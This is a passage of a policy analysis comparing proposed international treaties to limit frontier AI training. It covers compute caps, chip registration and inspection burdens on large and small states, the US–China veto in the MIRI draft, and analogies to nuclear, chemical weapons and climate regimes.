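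Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, use the Paris Agreement as a model for a binding AI treaty. They apply the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has duties but richer and more capable states have heavier ones. All states would share some general obligations, and each state's further commitments would depend on its capacity and technological level. Annexes would set rules for particular uses, such as biometric surveillance, autonomous weapons and criminal justice decisions.

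The proposal suits the harms that mainly concern Ullah and Sohail, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and disinformation. A country with few regulators might reasonably start with the worst uses and take longer over the rest. But Ullah and Sohail do not say where one tier would end and the next begin, or who would move a state between them. They want a treaty partly to stop companies from moving to countries with weak rules, yet lighter duties for poorer states would give companies a new reason to move there.

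The climate analogy fails for extreme risks. Warming depends on the world's total emissions, so exempting a small emitter does little harm as long as the large emitters make cuts. But if a single training run could produce an uncontrollable system, exempting just one country with enough chips would leave that risk in place. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and doubts that chip-producing states would keep supplying it.

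A treaty against extreme risks could still give poorer states more time for paperwork or ask them to contribute less money, but it could not safely delay the ban on dangerous training runs. A ten-year grace period like the one in the ozone treaty would let a state buy chips and train any model it liked until the deadline.

### Whether major powers accept limits on themselves

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three ways to control AI that has serious military uses. In a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, a few major powers continue to develop the technology under agreed rules of conduct. They keep it from everyone else and compensate the states they exclude. Under verified restrictions, the major powers also limit their own development, and other states or an international body check that they comply. In an international monopoly, one shared organisation controls the most advanced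 technology.

The non-proliferation regime is the easiest to set up because it protects the leaders' position. It can work without the consent of the states it excludes, as American export controls do. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a rival's laboratories. Cheating does less damage too, because a latecomer to nuclear weapons upsets the military balance much less than the first country to build them did.

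However, such a regime tends to weaken over time. The excluded states lose economically and press for better terms, companies in member states want to sell to them, and major powers are inclined to overlook violations by their friends. The regime also leaves its members free to take risks. With nuclear weapons, that risk levelled off once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate. Another warhead was then worth little to either, so they could agree to cut their arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that limiting the number of AI developers will not be enough if those who skimp on safety continue to gain from each more powerful system.

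Verified restrictions would deal with that risk, but history offers little encouragement. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties back to the mid-nineteenth century. They find no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Three treaties look like exceptions, and they explain each one:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that added little to a nuclear arsenal. It had no verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.
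- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few strategists thought they would be effective. It restricted deployment and left states free to develop them.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

The naval treaty of 1922 also fits the pattern. Although it limited battleships, the most powerful weapons of their day, its signatories could turn to cruisers, submarines and aircraft.

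This finding is a serious problem for a uniform cap such as the MIRI draft's, which asks the two strongest states to give up a technology that both consider decisive. But the finding depends heavily on its qualifications. After a state has given up a weapon, historians can nearly always describe the weapon as weak or replaceable, so it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

States gave up biological weapons partly because the weapons could harm their owners, and Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would do the same on a far larger scale. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would have less reason to seek superintelligence the way their countries sought the atomic bomb. Even then, a government might sign a treaty and continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

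Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments accept general limits most readily when they do not know who will win a race. Once a government expects to win, it prefers weaker rules or rules that keep others out. By that reasoning, the American lead in chips makes a tiered treaty more attractive to Washington and a uniform one less so. They also warn that a cap could hold many competitors just short of a breakthrough, which would increase the chance that one of them cheats. They think it is too early to say which of the three arrangements is the most feasible.

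### Joint projects that may exceed the cap

The idea of an international monopoly dates from 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a committee advising the US government, concluded that inspections alone could not make national nuclear programmes safe and that an international body should control uranium from the mine onwards. The plan failed, but Emery-Xu and colleagues see an advantage in applying the idea to AI. Inspectors would not have to judge whether each large training run was acceptable, because any such run outside the monopoly would be a violation.

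The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the most detailed plan of this kind among the AI drafts. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban every other developer from exceeding a fixed amount of training compute, and they suggest a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. National authorities would supervise training runs above a lower threshold. Any country could join the consortium. The limits would thus be the same for every state, but the consortium's laboratory would be exempt from the cap.

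States would still fall into different classes. Members would deny AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require broad participation in the ban but "narrow participation in the most advanced research" within the consortium. A small member could therefore give up its own large models and still have no scientists in the consortium's laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues give no rule for choosing which countries would take part in the research, and that choice might matter more to a government than membership itself.

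Other drafts contain similar exemptions. Miotti's *Taking control* would give MAGIC an exclusive mandate for frontier research and the task of preventing illegal development elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint laboratory could exceed 10²³ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and Clare (2024) wrote *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their proposal would set the threshold by risk instead of compute and confine very high-risk AI to an international laboratory.

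*A Narrow Path* is less definite about sorting states into classes. It proposes measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then international institutions to keep the peace between rivals, and then research on powerful AI under human control. The plan includes a joint project called GUARD, but the plan's summary does not exempt GUARD from the limits on everyone else.

Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, allied governments and Western AI companies would build frontier models in secure facilities. They could make agreements with adversaries later. The project would bring some non-leading states into the upper tier, but only those on good terms with the United States.

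An exemption is hard to reconcile with the reason for the cap. If nobody knows how to control a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, an international laboratory does not know either, and if the laboratory can carry out such runs safely enough, member states will ask why they cannot do the same under the same precautions. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would work differently from a company. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and attempt something stronger only if it succeeded. They also recognise that if a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest models much more powerful.

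Members would also need assurance that no single government could take over the laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building it somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons if another seized control. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China. Singapore might be reluctant to host a laboratory deliberately left open to attack.

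### Taiwan, the Netherlands and a Gulf host

Some states are important to AI but have no leading developer, and each sorting rule treats them differently. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which dominates both the making of AI processors and the packaging step that joins them to memory. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines are essential to TSMC. A third example, a hypothetical Gulf state, has a one-gigawatt data centre whose chips mostly belong to American companies.

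| Sorting rule | Taiwan | Netherlands | Gulf host |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model by mid-2025 | Lower class | Lower class | Lower class, unless it is Saudi Arabia |
| The American list of January 2025 | Top group | Top group | Middle group |
| Number of AI chips on its territory | Lower class | Lower class | Upper class |
| Number of AI chips its companies own | Lower class | Lower class | Lower class |
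| Home to a leading developer | Lower class | Lower class | Lower class |
| Leverage over the chip supply | Upper class | Upper class | Lower class |
| Self-declaration | Its own choice, if it can join | Its own choice | Its own choice |

The Netherlands' class depends on which rule is used, because the rules measure different things. Nobody is likely to train a dangerous model there soon, but no agreement could control the chip supply for long without Dutch participation. Belfield names the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea as five countries whose participation would be enough to start the Secure Chips Agreement. If leverage over the chip supply put a state in the upper class, the Dutch government would have a new reason to protect ASML's monopoly and other governments a new reason to break it.

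Taiwan has the same kind of leverage, but its legal position is much weaker. China claims it as Chinese territory, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it is not a UN member. The United States could put Taiwan in the top group of its own export list, but China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a separate state in any class. There is a precedent for working around this, since the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

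The Gulf state's class depends on how the treaty counts chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, its data centre would hold about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. If chips count towards the country where they are, the state joins the upper class because of machines that foreigners control, even though it has no leading developer. If chips count towards their owner's country, the state falls into the lower class, and any exemption for that class would encourage American companies to do their largest runs there. Under Belfield's test, the state could not import more chips until it had an effective regulator. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent this condition.

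An activity-based rule avoids the question in the Gulf, because the host has to stop any run above the limit on its territory, whoever owns the chips. A limit on runs alone would not cover manufacturing, which is the important activity in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Drafters could add a separate duty for that, for example by requiring any party that makes AI chips or the machines that print them to track each one to its buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because so few firms are involved. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Most of the work would fall on a few places without the treaty having to name them, though someone would still have to sign for Taiwan.

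## Monitoring and inspection duties

A party can enforce a limit on training only if it knows where the chips are. The MIRI draft therefore requires every party to locate its own chips, and it gives a country with very few chips the same instructions and deadlines as China.

### Finding, moving and registering chips

The duty covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, according to Scher and colleagues. A party may not split up a cluster or rotate chips between sites to stay under the limit.

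Each party has 120 days from when the agreement takes effect to find, move and register these clusters. It must give the Technical Body a register that lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and describes how they are networked. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The sites must be open to inspection, which might mean being within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a party has too many sites to monitor, the Technical Body can make it combine them.

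Chips would still belong to their current owners. A large data centre could stay where it is, with cameras and inspectors added, but a university would probably have to move its servers to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be too much of a burden, because researchers already rent computing that way. Complying would be harder in a country with no suitable data centre, which would have to build one or send the university's chips abroad.

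After that, a party must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips within or across its borders, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Read literally, this rule would cover the sale of even a single chip. Under the drafters' commentary, however, parties are expected only to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction.

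Declared sites must also accept continuous checks on what their chips are doing. Inspectors may work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

The checks could vary by site. A military or intelligence data centre could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Any party may have such a site, but the leading states have most of the large ones and so would benefit most. Scher and colleagues admit that this flexibility could damage the agreement if other parties thought it unfair.

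### The domestic research agency

Article IX requires each party to create an agency, or assign an existing one, to police restricted research. The restricted topics include better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The agency must keep in touch with researchers who work close to these topics, tell them which research is restricted, and penalise those who do it. It also needs a secure way to receive and contain accidental discoveries.

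A division of the Technical Body, with one representative from each party, decides which of these topics to ban and which to allow under supervision. Parties may not fund, publish or teach banned research, so a university with no large computing cluster might still have to drop a course.

The number of people to monitor is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In most countries, the agency would have few researchers to monitor, but it would still need staff who can tell a forbidden training method from ordinary machine learning. In a small country, the people best able to do that may be the same researchers it has to monitor.

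### American and Chinese inspectors

The duty to carry out inspections is not uniform across states. Each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Article IV does not limit their grounds for refusal to unapproved techniques or set a deadline for their decision.

An American laboratory would have one foreign inspector and one from its own government, while a Brazilian laboratory would have two foreign inspectors. Brazil would have no corresponding right to approve runs in California or Beijing.

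The two countries would also have a special role in policing research. They would interview people who have worked on restricted topics, although those people's own governments could supervise the interviews. They would also place auditors inside organisations that are hard to distinguish from restricted projects or that used to do AI research. In *Article IX* of the earlier version, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, these auditors came from the treaty's own international agency.

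Article X gives the United States and China a further advantage. Any party may use its satellites and intelligence services to check on the others, and no party may interfere. But the two governments must each run an independent verification effort, and the Technical Body must give them everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Other parties are not guaranteed this access.

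This access could expose commercial secrets. The Technical Body would monitor chip production as well as chip use. If it collected process data at a South Korean memory factory, it would therefore have to pass the data to two governments whose own companies make memory chips. The same article requires it to protect commercial secrets, but that does not help a company that wants to keep its secrets from those two governments. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States itself rejected a proposed method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information.

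Scher and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China would trust an international body's word about the other, and that two separate efforts provide a safeguard if one misses something. That is a good reason for the two countries to inspect each other's sites. It also gives both some reason to inspect elsewhere, since China could suspect an American company of moving a secret project to the Gulf. But it does not explain why no third country may take part in approving American and Chinese training runs. If superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, a country such as Brazil needs assurance as much as they do.

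Requiring both signatures would also make research in every other country depend on relations between Washington and Beijing. The last American–Russian nuclear arms treaty, New START, shows how quickly inspections can stop. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. If China withdrew its inspectors in a similar dispute, nobody in any member country could start a medium-sized training run unless the Technical Body had already granted an exception to the approval requirement.

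### Three parties and their costs

The burden of the common duties depends on how many clusters a party has. Suppose Party A has none. Party B has a commercial data centre with 2,000 H100-equivalents and four university clusters of 64 each. Party C has 3,000 clusters with a million H100-equivalents in total, roughly as many as China, and 2,900 of those clusters have fewer than 1,000 chips.

Party A still has to look for clusters. Satellites are little help, because a 17-chip cluster uses only about as much power as 17 American homes. The government would need a law that makes owners report their chips, and officials who can check sales records and visit buildings. It would have to confirm every 90 days that the register was still empty. The Technical Body could save the government much of this work by passing on manufacturers' sales records, but the draft does not require that.

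Party B could meet the deadline if its data centre had room for the 256 university chips, but its inspectors' workload afterwards would be a larger problem. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 64 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about 43 hours, so any university project that used a whole cluster for two days would need both inspectors on site. If each of the four groups ran one such project a month, the inspectors would have to decide 48 applications a year. Putting all the chips in one place would at least reduce their travel.

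After 14 days' notice, Party C would have 106 days left to move 2,900 clusters, or about 27 a day, with inspectors entitled to watch each move. This looks unrealistic. An appendix to the draft has a longer schedule, in which authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This schedule would also cover Party B's university clusters, but it conflicts with the 120 days in Article V, so negotiators would have to choose between the two.

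Suppose the smallest workable agency costs $2 million a year to run, and each cluster costs its host country another $50,000 for equipment, paperwork and escorts for inspectors. These figures are invented to illustrate how the burden is distributed.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered clusters | 0 | 5 | 3,000 |
| H100-equivalents in them | 0 | 2,256 | 1 million |
| Agency, per year | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
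| Monitoring of clusters, per year | $0 | $250,000 | $150 million |
| Total | $2 million | $2.25 million | $152 million |
| Total per H100-equivalent | No chips to divide by | About $1,000 | $152 |

Party C pays by far the most in total, but Party B pays over six times as much per chip, and Party A pays $2 million even though it has nothing to supervise. A large country's agency would cost more than a small one's because it would have more researchers to monitor. But even if Party C spent ten times as much on its agency, its overall cost per chip would rise to only $170.

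Even with money for fixed costs such as cameras, a small state may struggle to staff this work. It may have only a handful of lawyers and engineers who could do it, and they already have other jobs. Several small states could share an agency, much as Euratom, the European nuclear authority, keeps nuclear accounts for EU members. The MIRI draft would need a small change to allow this, since it requires each party to have its own agency.

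The draft spares small states the cost of the central institution. Members of the council, initially the United States and China, pay the Technical Body's regular budget. This roughly matches costs to chip ownership for now, but the obligation to pay depends on council membership, not on how many chips a state owns. A Gulf state with a million H100-equivalents would pay nothing towards that budget unless it joined the council.

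One uniform limit, the cap on challenge inspections, favours large parties. The coalition may carry out at most 20 of these short-notice visits to suspected sites in any one country each year. That is enough to visit each of Party B's clusters four times, but fewer than 1% of Party C's. The visits would add to routine checks, but Party C also has far more places to hide a cluster.

### Safeguards for three kinds of nuclear state

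Nuclear inspections are tiered, with lighter duties for states in the top and bottom tiers. Under comprehensive safeguards, non-nuclear-weapon states declare all their nuclear material, keep accounts of it through a national office and let IAEA inspectors check those accounts against the material itself. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide for this purpose, according to Scher and colleagues.

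The five nuclear-weapon states instead have voluntary offer agreements, under which each lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA inspects a few of them. President Johnson made the first such offer in 1967, while governments were still negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Japan and others had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors avoided them. The offer answered part of the complaint, but inspectors have little to detect, because the host may lawfully make weapons at sites not on the list.

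A non-nuclear-weapon state with very little nuclear material, such as less than ten tonnes of natural uranium, can sign a small quantities protocol that suspends most of the routine duties. Roughly half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members have one. The original version suspended so much that inspectors could hardly check whether a state still qualified, so the IAEA tightened the terms in 2005. States that accept the new version must report their nuclear material and admit inspectors, and a state planning a reactor no longer qualifies. Saudi Arabia kept the old version while it built its first research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

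The MIRI draft has no such protocol, but Party A could benefit from one. Under it, Party A could file a short declaration each year, accept occasional visits and use a neighbour's research agency. The main risk is speed, because a van can deliver 24 AI chips in an afternoon, whereas a reactor takes years to build. The lighter terms would therefore have to end as soon as the Technical Body approved a shipment large enough to form a covered cluster. The 14-day notice would trigger this change for lawful shipments, but not for smuggled ones.

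### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the same weapons for every member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it and, according to Wasil and colleagues, can send inspectors to any of the 193 member states. A member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that possess chemical weapons have extra duties. They must declare the weapons, destroy them under inspection and normally pay for both the destruction and the inspections. Eight states have declared stocks. The United States finished destroying its own in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline and at a cost of around $40 billion. The extra duties end once the weapons and the plants that made them are gone, whereas a nuclear-weapon state keeps its status under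 the NPT permanently.

The rule that a state pays to destroy its own chemical weapons can be applied flexibly. Albania, one of Europe's poorest countries, declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent that it had found in an old bunker, left over from its communist era, and the United States paid to destroy it.

Civilian duties under the convention also depend on quantity. For one group of industrial chemicals, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare its output, and inspections start above 200 tonnes. A country with no such plants has little to report, but it still needs a national authority and laws to enforce the ban. Nearly every member has named an authority, but dozens still lack complete laws more than 25 years after the convention took effect. Many of them are small states with little chemical industry. Article IX of the MIRI draft would require more, including an agency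 that can judge AI research, and it sets no deadline, so many small parties would probably take years to comply.

### Which model each draft follows

The common duties in the MIRI draft are closest to the chemical weapons model. Every party accepts the same ban and registration threshold, and a party with more clusters has more to move, register and open to inspection. Possessors of chemical weapons must destroy them, but the draft lets owners keep their chips and existing models under continuous supervision. Neither treaty gives any state powers like those the draft gives the two leading states. The OPCW employs its own inspectors, and a country's civilian chemical production does not need another member government's approval.

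| Draft | Closest model | Where monitoring would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chemical weapons, with two privileged inspecting states | Every party, in proportion to clusters above a fixed minimum |
| Miotti | Chemical weapons, including the ban on possession | Every party with a developer or user above 10²¹ FLOP |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Chemical industry inspections | States with developers above the audit threshold |
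| Stauffacher | Chemical industry inspections, at a very high threshold | States with the most advanced developers |
| Belfield | Nuclear safeguards as a condition of supply | Every state that wants large numbers of advanced chips |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Neither, because one shared laboratory is exempt | Every member, through national authorities |

Miotti's regulated range would cover a lot of work in small countries, since sixteen H100s could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about 17 hours. Their governments would have to supervise work that the MIRI draft does not regulate. Under Stauffacher's threshold, Parties A and B would have nothing to report under that proposal's binding rules.

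Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, AI safety institutes would have nothing to audit in a state with no large developer. Membership in the institutes' network is a harder problem. Ten governments and institutions launched such a network in November 2024 without China, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to accept audits from a body that excluded their government.

In Belfield's plan, national regulators could require risk assessments, approval before training, reports on data-centre use and checks before release. The international agency would judge these regulators, so a state that wanted to import advanced chips in bulk would have to meet the fixed cost of a regulator that satisfied the agency. Party A would lose little by going without one, but Party B would need one to expand its data centre.

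Two proposals from November 2026 start from the leading states. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes constraints on the development and deployment of frontier AI that others can verify and independently audit. Verification and audit duties would in practice fall on the states that host frontier developers, even if every party accepted them, because the other states would have no frontier development to report. The argument from mutual restraint also concerns two rivals and gives no reason to inspect Party A.

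*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the United States and China could check each other's commitments. If only those two countries took part, other states would not need to set up registers and agencies for monitoring. But they would have to take American and Chinese assurances on trust, unless the two agreed to share what their inspectors found.

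## Votes, vetoes and amendments

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides what to do when inspectors report a suspicious site. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China. Authority is tiered because only these two states can order a short-notice inspection, find a violation or permanently change the compute cap that every party accepts.

### What the council controls

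The council appoints and can recall the Director-General, who runs the Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. It also sets overall policy and adopts the budget, which its members fund. Article III requires consensus for every council decision to act, and each member can veto anything the Technical Body decides. The article provides no fallback vote, so either government could halt the agency by refusing to approve a budget or a new Director-General.

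In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the Director-General lowered the reporting threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP, for example, many more university projects in every member country would need approval. The United States and China would decide whether the new rule continued beyond the 30 days.

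Other parties can speak but not vote. The council may invite some of them to closed sessions, where they can join the debate and see sensitive information. Any party may recommend an amendment, which the council must consider but need not adopt. All parties may attend a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, but Article XIV gives the conference no power to change it.

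### A suspected secret project

Suppose Brazil has satellite images and a whistleblower's account of a hidden data centre in western China. Under Article XI, Brazil notifies China and informs the Director-General and the council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the site. If Brazil is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which the council must approve by consensus. No rule requires China to abstain, so China can block the inspection.

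China could block the later steps too, because the council also needs consensus to find a violation, call for sanctions or make a party give up chips. The United States could do the same if the hidden site were in Nevada.

If the site were in Argentina, the United States and China would decide whether it was inspected. Once they agreed to an inspection, Argentina would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving it. Argentina's one remaining protection would be that both it and Brazil must approve the inspectors.

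A site in Japan would be harder to inspect than one in Argentina because, although neither country would have a vote, Japan's ally, the United States, could veto an inspection on its behalf. The non-leading states would divide informally into those with an ally on the council and those without one.

If an inspection of a suspected secret Chinese project were blocked, the United States would want to know about the project as much as Brazil would, and it could still draw on its own intelligence and all of the Technical Body's data. Article XII also lets any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to air strikes, without the council's prior approval, but permission to attack a Chinese data centre is of very little use to Brazil. The council reviews such actions afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States could veto a finding against its own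 strike, but Brazil could not do the same.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is the reverse of theirs. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the rule would work against a major power.

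The ban on voting in one's own case would be hard to add to the MIRI draft. In a council of two, it would leave the suspected member's main rival to decide alone, which neither government would be likely to accept. A more promising change would let an inspection proceed if the other council member and, say, a third of the remaining parties supported it.

### Changing the agreement and leaving it

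The council can amend any article, including those that set out its own powers. It must send every party the proposal and an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", although the article requires the support of only two. The council could lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP for everyone, or exempt a joint American–Chinese laboratory from it, even if every other party objected.

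Non-leading states have more protection under the NPT. An amendment to that treaty needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. These protections also make the treaty hard to amend, and the parties have never done so.

A state that rejects an amendment to the MIRI draft can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention use nearly the same wording, but they require about three months' notice and the MIRI draft requires twelve. The amendment would bind the departing state during the notice period, because Article XIV has no opt-out.

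During the notice period, the withdrawing state must hand over all its covered chip clusters to an arrangement the council approves, or permanently disable them. Party B in the earlier inspection example had 2,256 H100-equivalents in covered clusters, which would cost about $70 million at 2025 prices. The same rule covers advanced chip-making equipment. If South Korea left because of an amendment, on which it would have had no vote, it would have to give up the factories that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

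A state that withdrew could still rent computing power in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could prohibit this if necessary. Other states could also still take Protective Actions against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in other treaties. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then leave. The concern is reasonable, since North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. But making withdrawal harder also weakens the threat to leave, which is the main way a state without a vote could influence the council.

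The United States and China would be under the same withdrawal rule, but the draft does not suspend a council member's veto during its notice period, so a departing member could help decide where its own chips went. Other parties also could not realistically force either country to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues mention some stronger measures, including having American and Chinese officials install switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters.

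### The case for a small council

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster, and the history of nuclear inspections supports them. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until February 2006. A response that slow would be useless against a data centre that can pass the compute cap in less than half an hour. However, the Director-General's emergency power already allows quick changes to the numbers most likely to need them urgently. An amendment to the council's own powers could wait for a wider vote.

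They also argue that the council reflects the bargaining position of the two leading states, since no agreement would work without them. Neither is likely to join a treaty in which smaller states could outvote it on a matter of national survival. This is a good reason to give each of them a veto, but a much weaker reason to let the two of them impose changes on everyone else.

An amendment to the UN Charter needs the support of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and then binds every member. If an AI treaty used the same rule, the United States and China could each veto an amendment but would need other states' support to pass one. But reluctant states could also block a necessary tightening of the rules. Drafters could reduce that risk by letting the treaty's council set the numerical limits and requiring the wider vote only for changes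 to the articles.

The consensus rule offers non-leading states some protection, because two rivals have to agree before anything changes. Scher and colleagues also expect it to make the agreement harder to weaken under short-term pressure. But the United States and China would agree most easily on measures that burden neither of them much, such as tighter research restrictions aimed at third countries, so the rule would protect other parties least against those measures.

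Scher and colleagues leave the council's final membership to the negotiations. A state with leverage, such as the Netherlands, could make a seat its condition for signing. Its chances of getting a seat would be worse after signing, because the council is kept small to make consensus easier and each new member adds a veto.

In 1963, the UN General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 without adding vetoes. Only one of the five permanent members voted in favour, but all five ratified the change within two years. The MIRI draft has no assembly in which other parties could apply similar pressure.

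A government that fears superintelligence more than it fears American and Chinese control might still accept these terms. It would be trusting the present leaders of both countries and their successors, possibly for decades.

### The IAEA's Board of Governors

Scher and colleagues describe their proposed council as emulating "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, not the NPT. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature. Its board also differs from the proposed council in size, membership and voting.

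Article VI of the IAEA's Statute provides for two kinds of seat on the agency's board. Each year, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects another 22 members for two-year terms, with a fixed distribution among the regions. In practice, the board has 35 members, 13 of them designated.

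The designated states have a more secure place on the board, but their votes count the same as other members'. The board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget and decides most other questions by a simple majority. In June 2025, it declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the finding, which China's vote alone would have blocked in the MIRI council.

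IAEA members are less equal when it comes to enforcement. If the board finds a violation, it reports the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. These five are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, and their weapons sites are outside the inspections that the board oversees. They could accept equal votes on the board partly because those votes did not threaten their own arsenals. An AI board with authority over American and Chinese data centres would demand more of the leading states than the IAEA's board does.

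An AI board on this model might designate the states most advanced in AI and chip-making, and let all parties elect the other members. South Korea and the Netherlands would have good claims to a designated seat, and so might Brazil if the board had to include the most advanced country in Latin America. To win over the United States and China, drafters could give them a veto over any increase in the compute cap but let a majority of the board approve inspections. An inspection in China could then go ahead despite Chinese objections, but smaller states could not vote to permit more dangerous training.

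### The UN Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

Stauffacher would have every state negotiate the binding rules on extreme risks, together with commitments on access to AI, in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule. The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025, but as of December 2026 neither is doing the work Stauffacher proposes for it.

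The stated purpose of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is to discuss cooperation and share lessons, and every country has a seat, according to its United Nations website. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In a United Nations transcript, a co-chair recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres called at the meeting for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

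Governments showed more interest in access to AI than in limits on it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. Universal access to AI came up repeatedly and seemed the theme most likely to produce commitments. Governments are therefore already interested in one of the two subjects that Stauffacher's plan would negotiate together, access and safety.

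South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Global Dialogue on AI in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes their task as getting governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Even if the co-chairs succeed, they will produce a list of priorities, not a treaty text.

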